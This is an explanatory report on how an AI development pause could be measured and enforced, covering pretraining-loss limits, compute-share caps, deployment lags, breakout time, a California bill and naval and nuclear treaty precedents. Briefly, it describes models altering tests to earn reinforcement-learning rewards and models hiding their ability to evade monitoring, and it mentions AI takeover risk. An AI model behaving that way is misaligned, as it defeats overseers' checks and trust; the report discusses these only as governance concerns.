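The faster rate is based on only a few models. The acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the curve may not correct for this.

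The acceleration could also be temporary. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the steep fall in loss was catching up, and extrapolating the trend into 2027 would overstate future progress. Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support, because its loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and METR sees a less marked acceleration in Anthropic's curve.

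Techkoll reports no matching acceleration in general capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. METR researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which can improve benchmark results without much change in loss. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while their loss barely changed, and in 2026 loss fell much more without an obvious jump in the indices. A fall of 0.05 in loss therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in ability, which is a problem for a limit based on loss.

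### One text, two token counts

The loss is an average per token, but companies divide text into tokens differently. The program that divides the text, called a tokenizer, has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's had about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer tokens, so the same text becomes fewer tokens.

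Suppose two companies test their models on the same passage, and both models predict it equally well. Adding up −ln p over all the tokens gives 200 nats for each model (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). The first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, and the second's splits it into 350.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the passage | 200 nats | 200 nats |
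| Tokens | 250 | 350 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Limit of 0.70 | Complies | Violates |

The second company appears to be far past the limit, although its model is no better at predicting the passage than the first company's. Davidmanheim points out that, in practice, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.

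A limit on loss per token would also give companies a reason to use longer tokens. If the first company improved its model until its total loss on the passage fell to 170 nats, its loss per token would be 0.68 and it would be in violation. If the company then switched to a tokenizer that split the passage into 220 tokens, the same total would give a loss per token of 0.77, and the improved model would be legal.

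Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes solves this problem, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Each ordinary English letter, space or punctuation mark takes up one byte. If the passage is 1,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.20 nats per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte. A limit of 0.70 nats per token under the first company's tokenizer would become 0.175 nats per byte, and both models would comply. Defenders of Pachocki's post replied that it was not a detailed proposal and that this adjustment was easy.

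Measuring loss per byte makes the companies' results comparable only if they also use the same text. Repetitive code is much easier to predict than a research paper, and each company currently measures the loss on its own code. Kaplan notes that outsiders can compare the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not the values. A treaty would need a shared dataset. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

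Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, has already measured the loss of open-weight models independently of the tokenizer, using web pages, code and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended. Results on these three mixtures agreed closely, but results on individual datasets sometimes agreed less well. A treaty should therefore use a broad mixture instead of a single company's code, especially if a few hundredths in loss could decide whether a model violates the pause.

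Testers would have to replace the shared text from time to time, because old text ends up in training data. A model that had memorized the text would get a very low loss, which would count against its developer. Testers could keep the scale consistent by measuring the loss of some older base models on both the old text and the new.

### What happens after pretraining

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published the loss of several models that Anthropic has also scored on its internal capabilities index.

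| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. If companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning before answering doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, so the limit wouldn't capture gains from longer reasoning either.

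Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the leading open-weight reasoning models. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

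If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, since companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Still, Ho and colleagues' figures imply a similar effect for a cap on training compute, which would cut yearly progress by a little less than half.

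Pretraining loss is still relevant. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Better pretraining can still bring large gains, and a limit that applied only to released models would have missed the November model.

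### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily raise its measured loss without making the model less capable, for example by changing the training or the test format. Companies normally want the lowest loss they can get, just as they want high benchmark scores, but a limit would give them a reason to raise their measured loss.

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite. The model could therefore be extremely capable and still comply with any limit on loss. An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but it shows that a few terrible predictions can outweigh thousands of good ones in the loss formula.

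Auditors could look for subtler versions by reading the training code and inspecting the data. They could also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had obscured. These checks would make the measure much harder to game but somewhat less simple. Outsiders would need access to a company's pretraining methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Even an honest auditor might sometimes not know what counts as gaming. For example, a company could switch to training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because that worked better. The models' loss on ordinary next-token prediction might then be higher than their ability would suggest. This would make the limit less meaningful, even though the company didn't intend to evade it.

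Stein-Perlman considers perplexity very easy to game. Davidmanheim replied that it is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its model's performance on a known dataset. Both may be right. A company that wants a more capable model works against its own interests by keeping the loss high, but near the limit, small sacrifices in capability might be enough. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from trying, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki's post does not name an outside body to provide that scrutiny.

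### A push toward reinforcement learning

The third objection is that the cap could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would expand reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

A model can earn rewards in ways its developer did not intend. For example, if a programming exercise checks only whether the tests pass, the model may alter the tests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of such training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Researchers still argue mostly in qualitative terms about which pressures in reinforcement learning make unwanted behavior more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures.

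Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. Companies were also expanding reinforcement learning before anyone proposed a cap, so it is unclear how much further a cap would lead them to expand it.

The size of the danger depends partly on how much reinforcement learning can achieve with existing base models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the foundation that gives a model knowledge, which later training helps it use. If that foundation limits what later training can do, a cap on loss would eventually slow progress from both. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably help build even more capable AI without further reductions in loss. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 favor their view but don't show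 how far the same methods could go.

### An incomplete limit and its supplements

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still think companies should adopt the limit. They consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI.

They argue that a partial slowdown is better than none. They expect companies or auditors to notice the most blatant gaming, and the parties could then amend the standard. The limit doesn't cover post-training, which makes it incomplete but not harmful, and negotiators could add other limits later. They accept that unused advances in pretraining would build up behind a cap, creating an overhang, but think the time gained would probably be worth it. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted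 research on better pretraining methods.

This conclusion depends on the first limit not displacing better ones. Larsen and colleagues mention this risk but think the value of establishing any real standard most likely outweighs it. But a company that had publicly committed to a limit on pretraining loss could use that commitment to resist limits on reinforcement learning, where Kaplan expects the company to direct its effort. The case for the proposal is therefore stronger if companies treat it as the first part of an agreement, as Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows. Larsen and colleagues also want a reasonable third party to rule on violations.

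Kaplan would still track pretraining loss, along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies and to keep working with outside evaluators who can audit what developers do.

The first addition would deal with the models in Kaplan's example. Suppose a rule bans any model with a loss below 0.89 or a score above 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 would break the loss limit, o1 and o3 would break the capability limit, and GPT-4o would comply with both. A company could no longer avoid the ban by shifting its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the index has the same weaknesses as any benchmark score. For example, testers can calculate it only after the model exists.

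A measure of how well models evade monitoring would be closer to Pachocki's milestone than loss is, because it would test whether oversight still works. But the measure would be hard to trust if models were good at hiding their ability to evade monitoring. The speed of AI research is a property of the company rather than of any single model, so a developer could exceed a limit on it by using its existing models more effectively, without training a new one.

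## Limiting a developer's activities instead of its models

A regulator can limit the speed of AI research by restricting its inputs, especially the computing power a company uses to improve its models. The company could then own a model of any size or ability, but it would commit a violation if it did too much of a restricted activity, for instance by using 20% of its computing power to develop better models when the limit was 15%.

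Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls such rules input limits. He contrasts them with safety gates, which require developers to meet a safety standard before they continue, and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks input limits have become popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but adds that they seem "fairly easy to game".

### The AI Futures Project's proposal

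The AI Futures Project has worked out an input limit in some detail. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with four steps that would show how a company divides its computing power:

1. The company logs all its computing work in a database. Each entry gives the chip type, the user and the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Entries for research include the code and data, and entries for customers' use of a model show whether it feeds into later training.
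2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI and human reviewers then separate capabilities work, which helps to make models more capable, from everything else. The company also estimates how much of its computing power was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of the research projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
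4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Projects that use more computing power are more likely to be picked in the random sample. With the suggested sample of 30, a project that used a tenth of the company's non-capabilities research compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and a project that used a hundredth would have a 26% chance.

Disclosure alone doesn't slow anything down, so the plan also caps the share that can go to capabilities work. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an imaginary company.

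| Use of computing power | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20% of the company's computing power. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, which lets the company keep earning money.

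Even the paced company in this example would violate the cap that Larsen and Dean (2026) have in mind. In the version of their plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, they estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

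In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocated its compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, but it did not commit to a cap.

A cap on capabilities work would cover reinforcement learning, data generation and small experiments, much of which escapes a limit on single training runs or on pretraining loss. Auditors could also find a violation within weeks instead of waiting to test a finished model. But the rule has to specify the period over which auditors measure the share. If the 15% cap applied to a yearly average, a company could use all its chips for capabilities work for almost eight weeks and comply by doing none for the rest of the year.

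### How much a cap would slow research

Tadepalli uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the imaginary company cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute, its research compute would fall to about 23% of what it was. With the same amount of labor, progress would be about half as fast (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52). But AI systems now do some of the labor, and they would have to run on the same capped chips. If they did nearly all of it, labor would shrink along with compute, and progress would fall to about 23% of its old speed. The cap would therefore slow progress more as AI took over more of the research, which is when its supporters most want a slowdown.

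However, a fixed 15% cap on research's share of compute cuts research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. A company whose computing power grew fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, would be back to its old amount of research compute about 13 months after the cap began. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, assuming that AI doesn't start a burst of software progress that needs no extra compute. By that model, progress should eventually return to its old rate under a fixed cap, unless regulators keep lowering the percentage.

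A country that adopts a cap alone may also lose ground to its rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can accept this risk because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The gap between individual companies is smaller, and Parrack puts a leading US laboratory at about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the American company capped capabilities work at 15% of its compute and the Chinese one still used 66%, the American company would have only about 80% of its rival's research compute. To have twice as much as its rival, it would need a cap of about 38%. Parrack's argument therefore supports a mild cap better than it supports the stricter one the AI Futures Project wants.

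### What counts as capabilities work?

An activity limit avoids the question of which models are dangerous, but somebody still has to decide which activities make models more capable. Dean and Larsen count any computing work that increases capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by describing their work differently, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would leave no room for safety research or for serving customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore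 exclude some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also consider it unimportant how the definition treats activities that use little compute.

Suppose a company under a 15% cap uses 13% of its compute for work that everyone agrees is capabilities research, and another 4% to study how to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning. The study makes the model easier to oversee, but the company can use the same method to train a model that is better at mathematics. Dean and Larsen's definition would count the whole 4%, putting the company in violation at 17%. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful work, which also favors counting the 4%, since research with such an obvious second use is hardly narrow. The drawback is that the easiest way for the company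 to comply would be to cancel a useful safety project.

In their August plan, Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a minimum share for safety research, on the condition that companies publish the code and results. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went into capabilities, and eventually rise to perhaps 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the work alone, but its competitors would benefit too, so auditors would not have to distinguish safety from capabilities as precisely. But companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of research they had to publish, making it less relevant to the models that matter.

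*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research. Committing to a fixed share for safety in advance had little downside unless safety work also advanced capabilities. In one scenario, taking compute from customers for early safety research cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also taking compute from capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point, even under the best rule tested. These results depend on the assumed benefit of safety research, but they give some reason to question Dean and Larsen's example, in which customers receive 32 of the 46 percentage points of compute taken from capabilities work and non-capabilities research receives only 7.

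Product development is just as hard to classify. Training a model to use one bank's accounting software looks like narrow product development and probably does little for AI research. Training the same model to program better also improves a product, but it speeds up the development of the next model. This training should count, because a definition that let the company exclude it by assigning it to a product team would fail Westover and Sheffield's second requirement. Designing the product's menus uses so little compute that its classification hardly matters.

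Compute used to serve customers normally doesn't count toward the capabilities total, but Dean and Larsen include the compute behind any conversations that the company later trains on, whether directly or after paraphrasing them. A company may decide to train on conversations months after it has published its figures. Either the old disclosure would then have to be reopened, or the compute would have to count in the period when the training took place.

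This case is harder if the company looks through all its customers' conversations and trains on only the best tenth. Dean and Larsen's category covers only the compute used to generate that tenth, which is about 2% of all compute in the example without pacing. If auditors also counted the discarded conversations, as the European Commission does with synthetic data, all 21% would count, and serving customers would by itself break a 15% cap. Lifland and colleagues would avoid the problem by having companies agree not to train on customer data at all.

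### Misclassification and outside computing

Dean and Larsen worry most that a company may classify capabilities work as something else, or benefit from capabilities work done on computers outside the audited total. They point out that either can happen without explicit deception, because a company under pressure to reduce its reported share has a reason to decide every doubtful case in its own favor.

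Computing outside the leading developers is a serious gap because there is so much of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Even an accurate record of those companies' activities would not cover the rest.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to evade it. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even when companies do try. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most about 16%.

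Even honest companies can calculate different shares of computing power for capabilities work from the same hardware. Suppose a company uses 200 new chips for capabilities work and 1,000 older ones for customers. If each new chip counts the same as an old one, capabilities work takes up 17% of the total. If a new chip counts double, the share is 29%. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion ratios between chips. They also want companies to disclose the figures through a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial reports, so that executives and boards have a reason to check the figures themselves.

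### Delays before a model can do research

A rule can instead restrict which models a company uses for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish two such rules. A lag makes a company wait a set number of months before using a new model for research, while a freeze rules out using models above a set level of capability. Under either rule, a company can train a stronger model and, in some versions, sell it. It breaks the rule only if it uses the model for research before the rule allows it.

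Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of nine months. METR measured time horizons doubling about every 89 days. At that rate, nine-month-old models would have about an eighth of the time horizon of the newest ones. If progress became twice as fast, they would have about a seventieth. A lag therefore restrains companies more when AI improves quickly, and people who doubt that AI will improve quickly have less reason to object to a lag.

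Anthropic is trying a much shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. At METR's rate, two weeks of progress adds only about 12% to the time horizon. The trial can show whether a company is able to enforce such a rule on its own staff, but it will hardly slow research.

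In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton proposes a variant without a fixed period, in which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's capabilities index. The rule would close that gap, though Brinton doesn't think it would be enough on its own. The rule would also give companies a reason to release models early, perhaps before they had finished testing them.

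elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag would have more effect later, when AI did most of the work. Lags don't remove the need for audits, though. As Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains, auditors would have to check that no internal work used a restricted model, that outsiders weren't doing the research with it on the company's behalf, and that the company had accounted for all its compute. They would also need to decide what counts as AI research, so the definition problem remains.

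### Keeping a violator years from danger

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Arms controllers call this period the breakout time. An AI pause could similarly base its limits on how long a skilled and well-funded violator would need to get from permitted systems to a dangerous one. A model that is harmless in itself could then be over the limit because it would let someone build a dangerous successor before inspectors could react.

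A rough formula is

breakout time ≈ research time + D / (n × s)

where D is the compute needed to train the dangerous system, n is the number of chips the violator has, and s is the speed of each chip. If D is 10^26 FLOP, a violator with 1,000 H100s at full speed would need a little over three years for the training alone. If better algorithms cut D sixfold, the same chips would need about six months. To restore the original three years, states would have to reduce the violator's chips to about 170 or push D back up by removing the models and methods that had lowered it.

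Under the formula, negotiators could permit stronger models if they allowed fewer chips, or more chips if they permitted only weaker models. The limit also has to be adjustable. If somebody leaked a much more efficient training method, every permitted model would be closer to a dangerous one, and states might have to order developers to delete the strongest models.

AI research is harder to fit into such a calculation than uranium enrichment, because a stronger AI model can speed up work on its successor, whereas partly enriched uranium doesn't make the rest easier to enrich. The last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system may therefore take less time than the fifth before it. For this reason, one advocate of the approach wants a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that even a large error would probably leave one year to respond. In September 2026, the advocate thought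 AI might be one or two years from fully automating its own development. If so, existing models were already over the limit, and the pause would have to begin by destroying some of them.

Breakout time is closer to the purpose of a pause than a compute total or a benchmark score, but nobody can observe it. An inspector could count the chips and test the permitted models, but would have to guess D and the research time. In practice, a treaty would use breakout time to choose its other limits, and a developer would violate the treaty by breaking one of those limits.

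### Rules triggered by a company's spending

Legislators can also base a company's duties on its size or research budget, without having to determine which of its models are dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment has argued that individual models are a poor target for regulation, which supports this approach. A company can divide its work among many small models, but it can't as easily hide a research budget of several billion dollars from its accountants and investors.

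SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, 2026, would place two of the limits described above on large AI developers. It would apply to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay, in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 1, 2027, these developers would have to keep their research compute below a set percentage and wait a set time before using new frontier models for research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting period.

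In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill but point out several gaps. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a company that spent $5 billion on research, with $900 million of it on such models, would not be covered. The delay also applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 within about 15 months to two years. The company-based trigger would therefore weaken just as the compute threshold inside it does. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

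Even without that exemption, smaller companies could do AI research with a large developer's models, and the results might get back to the developer. The bill also doesn't require independent verification of the compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

A spending threshold is also weak because money is only a proxy for danger. A small company with an unusually efficient method could stay below $1 billion and build something dangerous, while a large one could spend far more on mediocre models. The threshold seems a reasonable way to decide whose research to audit, but it would be a poor definition of a violation because it would forbid a company to grow.

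### What builds up behind each limit

Any slowdown can leave developers with resources or discoveries they are not allowed to use. If the restriction ends, this overhang may let them advance very quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and progress can catch up with where it would have been without it.

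A limit only on training runs creates what Lifland calls a software overhang, in which researchers continue to find better methods but can't use them in a large run. If those methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year, a run after a two-year ban would achieve as much as a run with 9 to 36 times the compute would have before the ban. Other countries could also steal the unused methods during the ban.

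A cap on capabilities work slows the search for better methods, so it should create less of a software overhang. But companies keep their chips, and one that has moved most of them to serving customers can move them back. Raising research's share of its compute from 15% to 66% would more than quadruple its research compute almost immediately. Its total compute may also have grown in the meantime.

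With a deployment lag, the overhang consists of finished models. When a nine-month lag ends, a company can immediately use nine months' worth of better models for its research. If the lag stays in force, the company gains access to them gradually, as each model reaches the required age.

Breakout time measures overhang, because it describes how fast someone could advance after breaking the rules. A treaty that kept it at three years would have to limit chips, research and existing models together, which is much more than the other approaches require. Company-based triggers can create an overhang in any of these three, depending on the limits they impose. They also let exempt companies continue their research, and the larger, restricted companies could adopt the results as soon as the restrictions ended.

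Governments can reduce the jump by lifting a restriction slowly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors adjustable brakes, such as caps that rise at a controlled rate or taxes that governments can vary, over a pause that is either on or off. It argues that nobody knows when a slowdown will be most valuable, and that pausing too early and then resuming may add no time to the critical period, or even shorten it. If regulators raised a 15% cap by five percentage points every three months, a company would need about two and a half years to get back to 66%.

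## How numerical limits have been repaired

Governments set numerical limits on weapons and technology long before anyone proposed an AI pause. Navies, weapons laboratories and chip companies designed right up to those limits, and sometimes exceeded them. Four precedents show the main ways to repair such a limit: defining exactly what to count, allowing for errors in the count, adding more measures, and banning a purpose as well as a quantity.

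### Agreeing on what to count

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies. The official text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924), limited the size of each battleship and the total each country could have, but it limited cruisers only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

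A ship's weight depends on what it is carrying. As Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains, the obvious approach was to weigh ships with some fraction of their fuel and supplies on board. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed more fuel than Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American cruiser would have less armor and fewer guns than an Italian cruiser of the same treaty weight.

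The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", which included the crew, ammunition and food but not fuel or reserve water for the boilers (the National Library of New Zealand holds a copy of the definition). No ship went to sea in that condition, but all five navies could calculate it the same way. The American cruiser Pensacola displaced about 9,100 tons by this measure and 11,500 tons fully loaded, so whether it was legal depended on the definition.

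An AI pause needs fixed counting rules for the same reason. Scher and colleagues propose one for numerical precision, since chips can perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. Their draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower their count by using less precise arithmetic. If equivalence is proportional to the number of bits, a run of 8 × 10^23 operations at 8 bits would equal only 4 × 10^23 at 16 bits, but the draft counts the full 8 × 10^23. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits counts as 1.2 × 10^24, which breaks the ban.

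Counting rules usually favor some parties over others, as the dispute over fuel showed. A state whose companies rely on generated data would want to exclude the compute used to generate it, and one whose companies rely on distillation would want to exclude the teacher model's compute. Negotiators would have to settle the rules before the pause began, while no state had a violation to defend.

Even a careful definition leaves room for argument. The United States converted two unfinished warships, the Lexington and the Saratoga, into aircraft carriers that displaced 36,000 tons, 3,000 more than the limit for such conversions. Another clause allowed 3,000 extra tons to protect existing ships against air and submarine attack, and the United States argued that this clause also applied to the carriers. Naval Gazing also describes extensive cheating by Japan, which no definition could have prevented.

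Navies also treated the cruiser limit as the standard size, according to StMU Research Scholars, a student research site. Because the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers each country could have, navies could keep building more at the maximum size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 dealt with this by dividing cruisers into two groups, with guns above or below 6.1 inches, and capping total tonnage, according to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand. It also extended the rules for standard displacement to all surface warships and gave submarines their own definition (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

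A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would probably lead developers to train many models just below the limit. Ten runs of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP would each be legal, though together they would use almost ten times the limit. A yearly cap of 3 × 10^24 FLOP on each developer's total would allow only three such runs a year. It would also leave less compute for small, harmless models, and inspectors would need records of all the developer's training, not just its largest runs.

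### Allowing for errors of measurement

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a clear limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests, but neither superpower could measure the other's explosions accurately. American seismologists estimated Soviet yields from shock waves recorded in other countries. Their estimates could be wrong by about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

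The two governments had expected some trouble and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This helped with such breaches, but it couldn't settle a dispute about the measuring method.

The Americans had calibrated their formulas at their test site in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmitted shock waves better, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. If seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, an uncorrected difference of 0.3 in magnitude inflates the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like one of about 380 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disputed the evidence.

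Better access to test sites resolved the dispute. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a cable buried close to the bomb. A 1990 protocol then gave each side the right to make such measurements whenever the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. American officials considered the method accurate to within about 30%.

For an AI pause, suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and outside estimates may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

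| Estimated compute (FLOP) | What the true figure could be | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10^24 | Below the limit | None |
| 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | Above or below the limit | Investigate |
| Above 2 × 10^25 | Above the limit | Treat as a violation |

Investigations have to start at 5 × 10^24, half the limit, because a run that inspectors estimate at 6 × 10^24 could have used 1.2 × 10^25. A run they estimate at 1.5 × 10^25 could still be legal, since it may have used only 7.5 × 10^24.

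Better measurements would narrow this range. With the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, investigations could start at about 7.7 × 10^24. Inspectors could also average, on a logarithmic scale, an estimate based on the model's design and one based on the hardware. If the two errors were independent and each was a factor of two, this would reduce the margin to a factor of about 1.6, and investigations could start at 6.1 × 10^24. But if both estimates left out the same reinforcement learning, averaging wouldn't correct the mistake, just as more seismic readings wouldn't have corrected the Nevada formula.

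Starting investigations at a lower compute threshold means investigating more legal work. If the pattern projected in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also holds below 10^25 FLOP, halving the threshold would add about 40 models by the end of 2028. But that projection assumes no pause. Under a ban, developers would have a reason to train just below the limit, so the share of models needing investigation could be much larger.

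A margin for measurement error also differs from the safety buffer discussed in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The buffer allows for later improvements to a model, which the article puts at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more training compute. To keep the improved model below the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP, states would have to set the limit between about 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Better access can help inspectors reduce measurement error, but it can't help them predict how much a model will later be improved.

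### Adding measures

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that both had high computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but fell outside the rule because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100.

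The substitute chips were still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Scher and colleagues estimate that this run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in their draft agreement.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the condition on data exchange. The new rule restricted any chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. It also restricted chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough, which made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. The A800 and H800 both exceeded the new limits.

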